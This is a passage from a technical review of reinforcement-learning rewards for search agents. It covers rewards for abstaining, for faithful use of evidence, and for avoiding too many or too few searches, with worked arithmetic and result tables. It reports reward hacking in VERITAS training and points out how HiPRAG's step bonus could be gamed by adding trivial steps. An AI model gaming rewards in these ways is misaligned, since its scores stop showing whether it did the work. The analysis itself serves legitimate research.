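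Changing the data instead of the reward had less predictable effects. When unanswerable questions made up 30 per cent of the training set, the agent without a warm start abstained on 52.2 per cent of the test questions, compared with 1.8 per cent for the agent with one. Adding examples of abstention to the warm-start data produced an abstention rate of 11 to 13 per cent, whether those examples made up 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the data.

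### Adapting the reward to the question

Zhang and colleagues' own method, AWA-RL, gives a larger abstention reward for questions that the model has found harder. They first run a checkpoint trained without abstention on every training question and record its success rate p, raising any value below 0.05 to 0.05. The base reward for abstaining is

$$R_{\mathrm{base}} = 1 - p^{\gamma}$$

The exponent γ, called the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1. A smaller γ reduces the reward for abstaining and so encourages the agent to attempt an answer.

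| Earlier success rate p | Base reward at γ = 1 | Base reward at γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

If the agent's chance of being right is still p, the break-even point is where p = 1 − p^γ. This gives p = 0.5 at γ = 1 and about 0.25 at γ = 0.2.

A second term corrects the reward when the agent abstains too often or too rarely. The target abstention rate m is the average base reward in the batch, with a minimum of 0.05. If the actual rate is a, the final reward for abstaining is

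$$r = \begin{cases} R_{\mathrm{base}} - \dfrac{a-m}{1-m}\,(1+R_{\mathrm{base}}) & \text{if } a \ge m \\[2ex] R_{\mathrm{base}} + \dfrac{m-a}{m}\,(1-R_{\mathrm{base}}) & \text{if } a < m \end{cases}$$

Suppose the target abstention rate is 30 per cent and a question has a base reward of 0.24 for abstaining. If the agent abstains in 65 per cent of attempts, the reward falls to −0.38, so abstaining earns less than a wrong answer. If it abstains in only 15 per cent, the reward rises to 0.62. Zhang and colleagues smooth the measured deviation over time and round it, so that the reward doesn't jump with every batch.

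The correction works like a thermostat and is probably what prevents the collapse. At γ = 1, the base reward for a question with a 25 per cent success rate is 0.75, fifteen times the fixed reward that made the agent abstain almost every time. Yet without a warm start, the agent abstained on only 36 per cent of questions at this setting. GRPO's arithmetic also supports this explanation, because in a group with no right answers only the sign of the abstention reward matters, and the correction can make it negative. A run with a fixed reward plus the correction would settle the matter, but Zhang and colleagues report none.

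The next table compares fixed and adaptive rewards for agents with a warm start, averaged over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

| Abstention reward | Right (accuracy) | Abstained | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% | 0.559 |
| Fixed, 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% | 0.649 |
| Fixed, 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 19.3% | 0.708 |
| Adaptive, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 30.6% | 21.0% | 0.699 |
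| Adaptive, γ = 0.25 | 50.9% | 22.5% | 26.6% | 0.664 |
| Adaptive, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% | 0.662 |

At γ = 0.2, precision rises from 0.559 to 0.662 and accuracy falls from 0.552 to 0.529. For every 1,000 questions, the agent gives 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer right ones. It therefore avoids about seven wrong answers for each right answer it loses, compared with about 2.5 under the fixed reward of 0.2.

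This comparison favors the adaptive reward, because the agents abstain at different rates and the first few abstentions reduce accuracy the least. A fairer comparison uses γ = 0.25, where the agent abstains about as often as with the fixed reward of 0.2. The adaptive reward still does better, but by only 2.1 points of accuracy and 1.5 of precision. Zhang and colleagues did not try a fixed reward between 0 and 0.2 with a warm start, so a smaller fixed reward might have come close to their best result. The evidence for the adaptive reward is stronger without a warm start, where it reached 0.591 precision and 0.459 accuracy at γ = 0.2, while all the fixed rewards they tried reduced accuracy to zero.

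The results also differed widely between the test sets, which the averages do not show. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the agent with γ = 0.2 abstained on 34 per cent of questions and its accuracy fell from 0.591 to 0.508. Its accuracy rose slightly on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. MuSiQue was the hardest set, but the agent abstained on only 14 per cent of its questions and answered 47 per cent wrongly.

The agent may also need a high search limit before it will abstain. When Yang and colleagues tested the model that Zhang and colleagues had released, it almost never abstained, even on questions whose evidence they had deleted. They allowed it four searches, and in 60 per cent of its attempts at these questions on one test set, it tried to make a fifth. Doubling the limit to eight raised the abstention rate only to about 0.5 per cent, so the limit may not fully explain why the model rarely abstained. Developers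 should test abstention under the search limits they intend to use.

### Using the group to decide when abstaining is justified

Liu and colleagues' method, BAPO, gives a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know", but only if none of the eight attempts in the group is right. It doesn't need success rates from an earlier model.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, each answer has probability p of being right, and the other seven attempts all give answers. Abstaining then has an expected reward of 0.5 × (1 − p)⁷. At p = 0.1 this is 0.24, more than the 0.1 expected from guessing. At p = 0.25 it is 0.07, so the agent should answer. The break-even point is about 15 per cent, but it depends on how many of the other attempts abstain. If they all do, none of them can be right, and abstaining earns the full 0.5. The expected reward for abstaining therefore rises as the agent abstains more often.

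Liu and colleagues use two safeguards against this feedback. Early in training, they apply the abstention reward only when fewer than 5 per cent of responses are abstentions. They apply it fully once validation scores stop improving. Even then, they switch it off for any question on which the eight attempts give at least four different answers, because they take this as a sign that the agent is still exploring.

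Their tests with a 3-billion-parameter model show how much the safeguards matter.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Accuracy | Precision | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 45.1% | 0% |
| Fixed, 0.5 | 30.6% | 62.4% | 53.1% |
| Only if no attempt is right, no safeguards | 37.8% | 56.0% | 35.2% |
| Only if no attempt is right, with safeguards | 44.8% | 52.8% | 16.8% |

On a 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised average precision over four multi-hop test sets from 51.7 to 57.8 per cent but reduced accuracy from 51.7 to 50.5 per cent. To check whether the abstentions were justified, Liu and colleagues gave the questions the model had abstained on to an agent trained without an abstention reward. That agent failed on 76.7 per cent of them, judged over five attempts, so nearly a quarter of the abstentions were on questions that an agent of the same size could answer at least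 some of the time.

### Abstaining on poorly covered subjects

AWA-RL gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions where the model's past success rate is lower. Language models tend to know less about minority cultures, under-represented groups and subjects documented mainly in less common languages. Zhang and colleagues warn that, under their method, people who ask about these subjects could repeatedly get "not enough information" while others get answers.

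Any break-even rule makes an agent abstain more often on poorly covered subjects to some degree, since an agent with less evidence is less likely to be right. Users may prefer this if the alternative is a false answer. But AWA-RL also changes the standard of evidence according to a question's past success rate. At γ = 0.2 and before the batch correction, the abstention reward is 0.45 for a question with a past success rate of 5 per cent and 0.04 for one with a rate of 80 per cent. If the agent now has a 30 per cent chance of answering each correctly, the reward favours abstaining on the first and answering the second, whereas a fixed reward would favour the same choice on both.

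The past success rate can also go out of date. Suppose the agent learns during training to find sources that the earlier checkpoint missed, and its chance of answering the first question correctly rises from 5 to 40 per cent. Abstaining is still worth more than answering, so the update discourages the agent from using what it has learned. Remeasuring success rates during training would reduce this problem. BAPO avoids it by using the current group, but it also gives its abstention reward most often on subjects where the agent usually fails.

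Nobody has yet shown how large the effect is. The rewards apply only to training questions, so the harm to users depends on whether the agent learns to associate whole subjects with abstention. Zhang and colleagues recommend bias audits but report no abstention rates by subject. A useful audit would compare subjects by how often the agent abstains on questions the corpus can answer.

### Right answers from unsupported reasoning

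Abstention rewards make a wrong guess costlier than abstaining, but a lucky guess still earns 1. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, therefore look at the reasoning between the first query and the answer. They call it faithful if its steps follow from one another, and they measure this at three points:

- **Reasoning to search:** does the query address a gap that the agent has just identified?
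- **Evidence to reasoning:** does the agent use the passages it has just retrieved, without ignoring or contradicting them?
- **Reasoning to answer:** does the final reasoning support the answer?

Xu, Wu and colleagues use a language model to judge the use of evidence. For the other two criteria, they mainly use automatic checks. A smaller model tests whether the query follows from the reasoning, and a string comparison tests whether the answer appears in the final reasoning.

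By these measures, a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent usually wrote sensible queries but often made poor use of the results. On HotpotQA, only 56 per cent of its reasoning steps after a search used the evidence faithfully. A version trained with a format reward was slightly more accurate on Natural Questions (0.488 against 0.480), but its score for using evidence was much lower (0.241 against 0.685). It tended to go straight to the next query without discussing the passages. In one trajectory, it wrote that it needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics and then immediately answered "Wilhelm Röntgen".

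That answer is right, and the agent may well have read it in a passage. The score shows only that the written reasoning did not mention it. A low score is therefore a problem for a user who wants to check the reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the agent guessed. A high score also doesn't prove that the written reasoning caused the answer.

Their training method, VERITAS, adds the last two measures to the exact-match reward:

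$$R = R_{\mathrm{EM}} + 0.05\,R_{\mathrm{evidence}} + 0.02\,R_{\mathrm{answer}}$$

Judging every trajectory with a large commercial model would cost too much, so they trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate one. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on 91 of 100 examples. The weights on the extra reward terms are small because larger ones reduced performance. A correct guess with no faithful reasoning still earns 1, while a wrong answer with perfectly faithful reasoning earns 0.07, so the extra terms mostly distinguish between attempts whose answers are equally good.

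The version with only the evidence term worked best. Averaged over the usual seven test sets, its score for using evidence rose from 0.608 to 0.697, and exact match rose from 0.431 to 0.447. Three more runs scored between 0.442 and 0.446 on exact match, so the accuracy gain is small but repeatable. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the evidence score rose only from 0.349 to 0.354.

The same 14-billion-parameter model supplied the training reward and scored the trained agent, so part of the gain in the use of evidence may come from the agent learning what that model scores highly. The string-comparison score, which this version did not train on, is a more independent check, and it rose from 0.808 to 0.869.

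Xu, Wu and colleagues rewarded only exact match during the first pass through the training data, then gradually introduced the evidence term. When they included it from the start, the evidence score reached 0.766 but exact match was only 0.433. They regard this as reward hacking, since the agent learned to earn the faithfulness reward before it had explored enough ways to find answers. Liu and colleagues delay their abstention reward for much the same reason.

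VERITAS gives no reward for abstaining. An agent that reads its passages carefully and finds no answer there still gains by guessing. Yang and colleagues combine both concerns in one reward, using training questions for which they know the passage that states the answer:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, and the agent retrieved the source passage | 1 |
| Right answer without the source passage | 0.25 |
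| Abstention after they deleted the evidence | 1 |
| Abstention on an answerable question | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −0.1 |

If the agent has the source passage, it should answer when its chance of being right is above 9 per cent. Without the passage, a right answer earns a smaller reward, so the threshold rises to 0.1/(0.25 + 0.1), or 29 per cent. Yang and colleagues also add a bonus for retrieving useful passages. The bonus is the same whether the agent then answers or abstains, so it doesn't change these thresholds.

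Before using this reward, they warm-started the model on trajectories in which the search continued until it reached the source. The resulting 7-billion-parameter agent had a precision of 47.1 per cent on the seven usual test sets, compared with 37.2 per cent after exact-match training on the same questions. Its exact-match score was slightly lower, at 34.9 per cent compared with 36.5 per cent. The agent abstained on 37.6 per cent of questions with deleted evidence, but also on 27.8 per cent of those with the evidence intact, so it was still poor at telling the two apart.

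The lower reward for answers without a source contributed little to precision. When Yang and colleagues removed it in one run, precision was 50.0 per cent, compared with 48.4 per cent in the matching run that kept it. The lower reward made more difference when they added eight passages that repeated the right answer without evidence. The agent then found the original source for 31 per cent of questions with the lower reward and 26 per cent without it. Such a reward requires training questions with a known source passage, which mostly limits it to datasets like HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

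## Too many searches and too few

An exact-match reward is 1 for a right answer whether the agent searched once or five times. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked how an agent's searches changed during training with an outcome reward. By step 50, the agent almost never answered without searching. The share of searches made after it already had enough evidence kept rising, to about half. Searching improves accuracy on many questions, so training probably makes the agent more likely to search on every question, including those where searching does not help.

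Extra searches take time and money, and they can also lower accuracy. In *AutoSearch*, Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen2.5-14B to run a fixed number of searches per question. On Natural Questions, accuracy was close to its best after one search. On the multi-hop set Bamboogle, it peaked at three searches and then fell, while a 7-billion-parameter model peaked at two. The right number of searches, which Sun and colleagues call the minimal sufficient search depth, therefore depends on both the question and the model.

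### Detecting a needless or a missing search

The three main tests for over-search count different things.

| Method | What counts as over-search | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| HiPRAG | The model can answer the query without the retrieved passages | All searches |
| SAAS | The agent searches although the model can answer the whole question unaided | Questions the model can answer unaided |
| AutoSearch | The agent could have answered correctly before its last search | All questions |

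*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests each search separately. The model being trained answers the search query without any retrieved passages, and a second language model compares this answer with the conclusion the agent drew from its search. If the two mean the same, the search counts as an over-search, meaning it was unnecessary. In the perfume example, the agent's third search was for the location of McComb. If the model can say without passages that McComb is in Pike County, Mississippi, that search counts as an over-search.

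Wu and colleagues look for under-search in the steps where the agent relied on memory. Another model checks whether each step's facts are correct and whether its conclusion follows from its reasoning. If either check fails, the step counts as under-search. In a manual review of 200 trajectories, 98.3 per cent of the over-search labels and 95.6 per cent of the under-search labels were correct.

These tests still misclassify some steps. The HiPRAG test checks whether the model can supply a fact without searching, but not whether the agent has already retrieved it, so a repeated search for the same obscure fact passes. A search for an obscure fact unrelated to the question also passes. The under-search test counts some errors of logic as under-searching, even though no search would have fixed them.

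AutoSearch finds redundant searches more directly. After each search, it prompts the model to answer from the evidence so far and compares this intermediate answer with the reference. Any search after the first right answer is redundant. If no intermediate answer is right, Sun and colleagues classify every search in the attempt as under-search. That label fits an agent that stopped too early, but not one that sent bad queries or faced a question the corpus cannot answer.

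### Why a flat charge backfires

The simplest way to discourage needless searches is to charge for all of them. If an agent makes N searches and each costs c, the reward is

$$R = R_{\mathrm{EM}} - cN$$

With c = 0.05, another search is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. A search that finds a missing fact usually raises the chance by far more, so this threshold looks harmless.

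When every attempt at a question fails, a penalty on searches favours the attempts that search less. Suppose five attempts at a hard question make 0, 2, 2, 3 and 3 searches, and all give wrong answers. Without a penalty, their rewards would be equal and GRPO would give each an advantage of zero. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, the rewards are 0, −0.10, −0.10, −0.15 and −0.15, and the advantages are +1.83, 0, 0, −0.91 and −0.91. The update therefore favours the attempt that guessed without searching. A smaller penalty would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

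Groups in which every answer is wrong are most common early in training and on hard questions, where an agent most needs to search. A flat penalty on searches can therefore teach the agent to stop searching before it has learned how, much as a small reward for abstaining taught Zhang and colleagues' agent to stop answering.

When Tang and colleagues trained a model with a fixed penalty for searching, the number of searches dropped sharply, accuracy stayed below that of training without the penalty, and the run collapsed around step 250. They also found that the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7 per cent at step 100 to 24.3 per cent at step 300, so any fixed list of questions that need a search would go out of date.

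### An estimated optimum and a confidence threshold

Sun and colleagues describe OTC, a 2025 method by Wang, Qian and colleagues, as basing a trajectory's reward on how its number of tool calls compares with an estimated optimal number. If a question needs three searches, the estimate can be three, so an agent that makes three searches is not at a disadvantage.

The weakness of this approach is its estimate of how many searches a question needs. If the estimate comes from the agent's own successes, one lucky guess after a single search can make it too low. Wu and colleagues warn that rewards based on the number of retrievals can still teach a model to avoid searches it needs.

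Search Wisely (2025), an earlier method from some of the HiPRAG researchers, uses the model's confidence instead of a count. It rewards search decisions that the model makes with confidence above a set threshold. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of 3-billion-parameter agents, Search-R1 averaged 2.45 searches per question. They report an average of 2.15 for Search Wisely, but their figures for the seven test sets average 1.95. In their main comparison, Search Wisely's accuracy by cover exact match was 62.5 per cent, against 60.3 per cent for Search-R1.

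However, a model can be confident in a search query even when it could answer without searching. Wu and colleagues call confidence thresholds imperfect proxies for this reason, and HiPRAG replaces them with a judgement of each step.

### HiPRAG: a bonus for well-chosen steps

HiPRAG requires the agent to divide its reasoning into marked steps, each of which either uses a search or relies on memory. A step is well chosen if it is neither over-search nor under-search. Let A be 1 for a right answer and F be 1 for a well-formed trajectory, and 0 otherwise. If N_good of the N steps are well chosen, the reward is

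$$R = 0.8A + 0.2F + 0.4\,A\,F\,\frac{N_{\mathrm{good}}}{N}$$

A correct answer in the right format earns between 1 and 1.4. One reached in four steps, including one needless search, earns 1 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 1.3. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2 regardless of how many searches the agent made, so when every attempt in a group is wrong, the one with the fewest searches no longer gets a higher reward.

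Because the bonus depends on the share of steps that are good, a needed search does not reduce the reward. However, an agent can raise that share by adding easy steps it doesn't need. An agent with one good step and one needless search earns 1.2, but if it adds two trivially true statements from memory as separate steps, it earns 1.3. Wu and colleagues do not report whether their agents learned to do this.

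They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO and rewarded the two kinds of step separately to see what each half of the bonus contributes. The over-search rate below is a share of search steps, and the under-search rate is a share of steps without a search.

| Bonus for avoiding | Cover exact match | Over-search rate | Under-search rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Over-search only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
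| Under-search only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

The second row shows that discouraging over-search alone raises under-search, even when a judge examines each step and wrong answers are exempt. Nearly all the accuracy gain came from the half of the bonus that discourages under-search. Adding the over-search half raised accuracy by only 0.8 points and more than doubled the under-search rate, so the case for using both is weaker than Wu and colleagues suggest.

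The effect on over-search is also uncertain. The agents in the second and fourth rows have identical over-search rates, to the decimal, on all seven test sets. That is very unlikely for two separately trained agents, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

The best 7-billion-parameter agent, trained with GRPO, reached 67.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 61.2 per cent without the bonus. The bonus also lowered its over-search rate from 5.2 to 2.3 per cent. Wu and colleagues report a larger drop, from over 27 per cent, because they compare the agent with earlier work. Among the 3-billion-parameter agents compared, HiPRAG averaged 1.75 searches, 29 per cent fewer than Search-R1 and about 10 per cent fewer than Search Wisely, if Search Wisely's average is 1.95. Judging the steps took 13 per cent of the training time.

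Two other groups later tested 7-billion-parameter HiPRAG agents, with very different results.

| Tested by | Accuracy | Searches per question | Over-search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 67.2% (cover exact match) | – | 2.3% of searches |
| Tang and colleagues | 49.8% (language model as judge) | 2.19 | 19.5% of searches |
| Sun and colleagues | 35.9% (exact match) | 1.39 | 2.2 to 18.9% of questions, depending on the test set |

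Much of the gap in accuracy probably comes from the scoring. HiPRAG trains with cover exact match, which doesn't reward agents for keeping their answers short enough for exact match. The gap in over-search is harder to explain, because Tang and colleagues say they followed Wu and colleagues' definition. By that measure, their HiPRAG agent over-searched slightly more than one they had trained with plain GRPO, at 15.4 per cent.

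Tang and colleagues also found that the HiPRAG agent searched on every question that the model could answer unaided. Similarly, Wu and colleagues reported that their 3-billion-parameter HiPRAG agent averaged 1.01 or 1.02 searches on each of the three single-hop sets, which suggests that it searched once almost regardless of the question. HiPRAG seems to have been better at preventing second and third searches than at preventing the first.

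### SAAS: different charges for easy and hard questions

SAAS uses the model's current ability to decide which searches to charge for. For each training question, the model makes four attempts without a search engine and four with one. The results put the question into one of three classes:

- **No search needed:** at least two of the four attempts without search are right. Every search costs 0.05.
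- **Search needed:** no attempt without search is right, but at least one with search is. Only searches beyond the minimum sufficient count cost 0.05 each.
- **Undetermined:** anything else. Searches cost nothing.

The minimum sufficient count, N_min, is the smallest number of searches in any successful attempt with search. If α = 0.05, the reward for an attempt with N searches is

$$R = F_1 - \begin{cases} \alpha N & \text{if no search is needed and } F_1 = 1 \\ \alpha\,(N - N_{\min}) & \text{if search is needed and } F_1 = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

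The third line applies no penalty to answers that are not fully correct. Tang and colleagues also apply no penalty until validation scores stop improving, so that the agent first learns to use the search engine.

Without search, the model answers the easy question "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" correctly in all four attempts, but never answers the hard question about the perfume correctly. The search counts in this example are invented.

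| Question | Searches | Answer | Charge | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | Right | 0 | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| Easy | 1 | Right | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Easy | 1 | Right | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Easy | 2 | Right | 0.10 | 0.90 | −1.41 |
| Hard | 1 | Wrong | 0 | 0 | −1.72 |
| Hard | 2 | Right | 0 | 1.00 | +0.74 |
| Hard | 3 | Right | 0.05 | 0.95 | +0.61 |
| Hard | 5 | Right | 0.15 | 0.85 | +0.37 |

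On the easy question, the update favours answering from memory. On the hard question, N_min is 2, and the attempt with the fewest searches gets the lowest advantage because its answer is wrong. The attempt with five searches still gets a positive advantage.

The minimum sufficient count, N_min, has little effect on this result. If SAAS penalized every search behind a correct answer to the hard question, the rewards would be 0, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.75, and the advantages would be −1.71, +0.75, +0.62 and +0.34, almost the same as before. If all four answers were correct, the advantages would be exactly the same, because subtracting N_min raises every reward by the same amount and GRPO then subtracts the mean.

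The main protections for hard questions are therefore the exemption for wrong answers and the delay in applying the penalty. Tang and colleagues' tests with a 3-billion-parameter model support the importance of the delay, since applying the penalty from the start reduced accuracy from 45.8 to 40.9 per cent and the average number of searches from 1.13 to 0.95.

Other tests suggest that classifying questions matters more than this arithmetic implies. Accuracy was 42.8 per cent when Tang and colleagues classified the questions only once, using the untrained model, and 43.1 per cent when they counted a question as easy after a single right answer without search. They give one score per setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They did not report a test that applied a late penalty to every search used to reach a right answer, without classifying questions.

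SAAS also depends on variety among the attempts. If all four attempts with search make just one query, at the start, they receive the same reward and the penalty has no effect. The attempts without search provide no contrast, because SAAS standardises the two groups separately. This may be why the trained 7-billion-parameter agent still searched on 46 per cent of the questions it could answer unaided, compared with 100 per cent under plain GRPO.

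The next table compares the same two agents on each test set, with a language model judging the answers.

| Test set | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, SAAS | Searches, GRPO | Searches, SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73.9% | 74.0% | 2.26 | 0.56 |
| PopQA | 48.0% | 47.4% | 2.40 | 1.01 |
| Natural Questions | 48.3% | 47.8% | 2.32 | 0.74 |
| HotpotQA | 57.6% | 53.6% | 3.02 | 0.96 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49.2% | 45.9% | 3.86 | 1.18 |
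| MuSiQue | 25.3% | 22.6% | 3.63 | 1.30 |
| Bamboogle | 48.8% | 49.6% | 3.10 | 1.02 |
| Average | 50.2% | 48.7% | 2.94 | 0.97 |

On single-hop questions, SAAS removed more than half of the searches with almost no drop in score. On three of the four multi-hop sets, its score fell by between 2.7 and 4 points. On HotpotQA, the agent averaged less than one search per multi-hop question, so it was probably skipping some searches it needed. Tang and colleagues do not report an under-search rate, which could confirm this.

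The trade-off was better with the two smaller models. With the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 46.5 to 45.8 per cent while searches halved, from 2.26 to 1.13. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell from 53.6 to 52.8 per cent and searches from 2.21 to 1.25. The saving also depends on which agent SAAS is compared with. Tang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent averaged 1.25 searches, close to SAAS's 0.97, but its accuracy was only 42.9 per cent.

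### AutoSearch: a reward for each search

SAAS finds the minimum sufficient count by comparing attempts, while AutoSearch finds it within a single attempt. It uses the intermediate answers described earlier. If the first right intermediate answer comes after search t_c, then search t earns approximately

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0.4/t_c - 0.05 & \text{if } t \le t_c \\ -0.1 & \text{if } t > t_c \\ 0.025 & \text{if no intermediate answer is right} \end{cases}$$

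If searches are numbered from 1 and search t_c gives the agent the answer, the useful searches earn 0.4 − 0.05t_c in total. An agent that has the answer after two searches and stops earns 0.30. A third search reduces this to 0.20 and a fourth to 0.10. On a question where the agent needs three searches, stopping after the third earns 0.25, so the reward favours finding the answer in fewer searches but does not encourage the agent to stop before finding it.

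The full reward also includes 1 for a correct final answer, 0.1 for correct format, and a quality reward for each search. The quality reward is the amount by which the search improves the F1 score of the best intermediate answer so far. Sun and colleagues trained with PPO and gave each search its own reward, so a redundant third search is penalized directly while the two useful searches before it keep their rewards.

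AutoSearch discourages redundant searches, but it rewards a first search even when the agent already knows the answer. The program collects intermediate answers only after searches, so t_c cannot be 0. An agent that answers correctly from memory earns 1.1. If it searches once first, it also earns 0.35 for efficiency and up to 1 for quality. The 3-billion-parameter agent behaved accordingly, averaging 1.03 searches on Natural Questions, 1.05 on TriviaQA and 1.07 on PopQA. The SAAS agent of the same size averaged 0.72, 0.66 and 1.01.

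The next table gives exact match and search counts averaged over six test sets.

| Agent | Exact match | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, Search-R1 | 32.9% | 1.52 |
| 3B, AutoSearch without the efficiency reward | 43.3% | 3.28 |
| 3B, AutoSearch | 44.3% | 1.36 |
| 7B, Search-R1 | 46.8% | 2.36 |
| 7B, AutoSearch | 48.0% | 1.27 |

At 3 billion parameters, the efficiency reward cut searches by more than half without reducing accuracy. However, the agent trained without it searched more than twice as often as Search-R1, so the efficiency reward was mostly undoing an effect of AutoSearch's other rewards. Those other rewards must also account for most of the large lead over Search-R1 at this size, since the agent scored 43.3 per cent without the efficiency reward. The 7-billion-parameter result is a better measure of the whole method. At that size, AutoSearch nearly halved the searches compared with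 Search-R1 and scored 1.2 points higher. It scored 1 point lower on HotpotQA and 4.9 points higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

### Paying the agent to search more

AutoSearch's 0.025 for each search in a failed attempt is a small payment for persistence. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SE-Search*, make the same idea a larger part of their design. Their query reward charges for searches when the answer is right and pays for them when it is wrong:

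$$R_{\mathrm{query}} = \begin{cases} -\max(1, N) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \min(5, N) & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The count N includes only queries of moderate length that differ enough from earlier ones, so the agent cannot collect the query reward by repeating itself. This reward has a weight of 0.01, which shrinks to 0 over the first 150 training steps. At full weight, three valid queries lower the reward for a right answer by 0.03 and raise the reward for a wrong one by 0.03. These changes are far too small to give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one.

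This reverses the effect of a flat penalty on hard questions. If all attempts fail, those with more valid queries get higher advantages, so the agent tries further searches instead of giving up. On easy questions the agent learns to search less, but only down to one search, because the max(1, N) term equals 1 whether the agent answers from memory or after one query.

The trained 3-billion-parameter agent searches more on multi-hop questions, averaging 1.54 searches, than on single-hop ones, where it averages about one. During training, its overall average fell from 1.53 to 1.32 searches per question while accuracy rose from about 0.36 to 0.41. In the final test, it averaged 0.420 exact match over the usual seven datasets, compared with 0.312 and 0.336 for two Search-R1 agents of the same size.

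The query reward was one of several changes in SE-Search, which also makes the agent write down useful facts after each search and rewards it if these notes contain the answer. In a shorter experiment, Li and colleagues added the changes one at a time. The notes raised average accuracy from 0.344 to 0.363, and the query reward raised it further, to 0.394, with the largest gains on multi-hop sets. The experiment did not test the reward for searching separately from the limits on length and similarity. The limit on similarity was 0.3, but the trained agent's queries had an average similarity of about 0.5, so many second and third queries may have received no reward.

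LexiHorizon gives a bonus for tool calls only when the answer earns credit, so it encourages long searches that succeed, whereas SE-Search encourages more searching after failure. Once the agent can answer a question, SE-Search favours the right answer with the fewest queries, while LexiHorizon favours the one with the most calls.

### When the question has no answer in the corpus

These rewards also differ on questions that no amount of searching can answer. Zhao and colleagues checked the Wikipedia corpus and found that such questions are common in training data. Suppose every attempt at one of them fails and earns no partial credit.

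| Reward | Effect of one more search | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | None | Nothing |
| Flat charge | Loses c | To search less |
| HiPRAG | None, because the bonus requires a right answer | Nothing about searching |
| SAAS | None, because wrong answers are exempt | Nothing |
| AutoSearch | Gains 0.025 | To keep searching |
| SE-Search | Gains up to 0.01 for a valid query, up to five queries | To keep searching |
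| LexiHorizon | None, because the accuracy reward is 0 | Nothing |

SE-Search's reward for valid queries is tiny, but under GRPO its size hardly matters when the attempts' rewards are otherwise equal. If four attempts make one valid query each and the fifth makes five, the fifth gets an advantage of +2. This is useful if the answer was in the corpus and the agent hadn't found it. On an unanswerable question, the same update trains the agent to search up to the limit for nothing. The reward encourages persistence in both cases because it can't distinguish between them when every attempt fails.

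LexiHorizon avoids paying for futile searches, but it also offers no help on a hard question that the agent has not yet solved. A lucky guess changes this. If one attempt guesses correctly after 20 useless calls, it earns the accuracy reward plus a bonus, and the update makes its long search more probable along with its guess. The same guess under SAAS would place the question in the class that needs search and set N_min to 20, although none of those searches found anything. (SAAS allows only five searches, so in practice the figure would be lower.)

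None of these rewards trains the agent to search a reasonable number of times and then say that it found no answer. SE-Search counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer but still rewards the queries before it. Adding a reward for abstention would help, but if every search also carried a penalty, the agent would get the most reward by abstaining before it searched. SAAS and AutoSearch avoid this kind of problem on answerable questions by comparing the agent with its first or shortest success. An unanswerable question has no success to compare with, so it has no minimum sufficient number of searches. Developers therefore need another way to tell when further searching has stopped being useful.

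## How long the agent should reason

An agent also writes reasoning between its searches, and an exact-match reward does not depend on how much it writes. Length still matters because each token takes time and computing power to generate, and an agent that writes too much can reach a length limit before it answers.

An agent's reasoning can be short because a token or turn limit stopped the attempt before the agent answered, or because the agent learned to write little when brief attempts received higher rewards. Exact match gives a cut-off attempt 0, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. A brief attempt with the right answer gets 1, even if the agent skipped a check it should have made.

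### Attempts cut off by a limit

*DAPO* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant that discards all-right and all-wrong groups, argues that scoring a cut-off attempt as a failure adds noise to training, because it can punish sound reasoning merely for its length. The paper offers two remedies. Overlong filtering leaves cut-off attempts out of the update. Soft overlong punishment subtracts an amount that grows as a response approaches the limit. *ReSPO* (2026) uses a version for responses of up to 8,192 tokens, where a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. For a response of L tokens, the penalty is

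$$P = \max\left(0,\ \frac{L - 4096}{4096}\right)$$

A right answer of 6,144 tokens earns 0.5. A right answer at the length limit earns 0, which is still more than the −1 for a short wrong answer. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) shows that developers who score answers 1 or 0 have to halve the length penalty to keep the same balance. Otherwise, a right answer at the limit would earn no more than a short wrong one.

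Suppose a group of five attempts contains one right answer, three short wrong answers and one attempt that ran out of tokens. The right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong ones earn 0.

| Treatment of the cut-off attempt | Its reward | Advantage, right | Advantage, wrong | Advantage, cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a wrong answer | 0 | +2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Left out of the update | 0 | +2.00 | −0.50 | – |
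| Halved soft penalty | −0.5 | +1.84 | −0.20 | −1.22 |
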